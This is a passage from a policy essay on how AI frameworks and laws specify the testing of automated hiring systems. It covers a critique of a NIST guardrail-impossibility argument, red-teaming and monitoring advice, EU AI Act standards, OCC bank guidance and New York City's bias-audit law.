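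The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that could produce a certain prompt. A guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof lacks the further argument needed for that step. The search in step 3 even assumes that a program can go through all the unacceptable prompts up to a given length, and such a program could also recognise them. An impossibility result would also have to include some condition about letting ordinary prompts through, because a filter that blocks every prompt is robust but useless.

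Another theorem covers real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so someone could in principle examine them all, but Vassilev points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to do so. For a company deciding how far to trust a test, this practical limit is a more direct reason for caution than the analogy with Gödel.

NIST advises organizations to have red teams search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The theorem alone doesn't show that updates help, because it would apply to the updated guardrails too. The case for updating is economic, as Vassilev aims to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. If an applicant needs 2,000 attempts to find hidden text that works, few will try, although a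 company that sells CV templates might.

Regardless of the proof, continuous monitoring is still better than one-off approval, because attackers learn, vendors release new versions, and the applications themselves change. Tests before deployment remain necessary too, since monitoring detects a fault only after it has affected real applicants. The same changes are a reason for frameworks to require repeated attacks by a described procedure instead of a fixed list of attacks. They do not affect whether frameworks should specify how to compare shortlisting rates.

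### A stable framework with separate test standards

One compromise is to keep the framework general but have it require the use of separate test standards, which committees can revise more often. For example, the framework could require vendors to measure accuracy by the current edition of a named standard. The committee could then improve the test method without any change to the framework.

NIST has already drafted separate guidance on automated benchmark tests for language models. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, was one of 18 groups that asked NIST in March to add explicit civil rights requirements to that guidance and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. Such benchmarks would give the civil rights groups comparable results, which a duty to test alone would not.

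The compromise works only if the framework makes the test standard compulsory and the test standard is finished. ISO/IEC 42001 does not make one compulsory, and the standard on red-teaming is unfinished. If a standard is revised often, scores under one edition may not be comparable with scores under the next. The methods for testing accuracy and differences between groups are ready, so for these the compromise looks better than leaving the methods open. For security, a framework could at present require little more than a thorough report of what the red team tried.

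### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which has legal force, is the largest trial of this compromise. The Act classifies systems that filter job applications as high-risk. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life cycle. Its provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

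These duties are firmer than those in the voluntary frameworks. The retailer would receive an accuracy figure without having to ask, and the vendor would have to choose its threshold before seeing the result. But the vendor would still choose both the metric and the threshold, though they would have to be appropriate. As written, Article 15 is therefore at level 2 for accuracy, the same as NIST's framework.

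The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write and which are to include specifications for accuracy and robustness. According to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, if a system conforms to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. The Commission first reviews whether the text reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, so there can be a delay after a standard is finished.

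The standards for the EU AI Act are late, and the one on how a company organises its work is again ready before the one on how to test the product. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, on quality management, as published in 2026. It lists the standard on risk management and the first part of a framework on trustworthiness as still under development. The second part of that framework is meant to cover accuracy and robustness.

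CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to publish first editions sooner by skipping the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation goes well. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. They leave comments from the consultation to the next edition, so companies may have to follow a text with known faults.

The delay has affected the law itself, which can hardly take full effect before the separate test standards it depends on are ready. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, the requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in certain regulated products. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed a package of simpler digital rules on 19 November 2025. The package would postpone the requirements to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as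 recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those dates appear to apply now, though a vendor should confirm them in the amended Act.

### US bank examiners

American bank regulators, by contrast, have removed detail from their guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and can take action against unsafe practices. In April, the OCC (2026) and two other regulators replaced their earlier guidance on the risks of banks' models. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, agreed that the old guidance did not suit language models but objected that nothing had replaced it for those models. It predicted that examiners would still ask each bank to explain its testing.

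Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz that, by the summer, examiners were raising AI in every routine bank examination without mandating specific practices.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use "SI". It has 16 components, from privacy to cybersecurity, and calls for stronger controls where a failure could have more serious consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

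Testing is one of the 16 components and takes up about a page. Its main principle, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), is that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The monitoring section says the same of metrics and thresholds, and suggests watching for rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

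The OCC's supervisory framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework therefore cannot reach level 2 for any property. But the examiners who read it have real power over banks, so a bank has good reason to bring test results, even though it has to guess which ones will satisfy the examiner.

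### A narrower law

A law can specify testing in more detail when it covers a single use of AI and a single property. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that screen candidates for jobs in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules require the audit to calculate the same ratio of selection rates as in the four-fifths rule, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group.

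That puts the law at level 3 for fairness, above the EU AI Act and every general framework except AI Verify. The city could be this specific because the calculation is decades old and the same for every employer. But specifying only the calculation has limits. The required categories leave out age, and the city sets no minimum ratio. An auditor who found the retailer's ratio of 0.70 would have to report it, but under this law the retailer could publish the figure and keep using the system.
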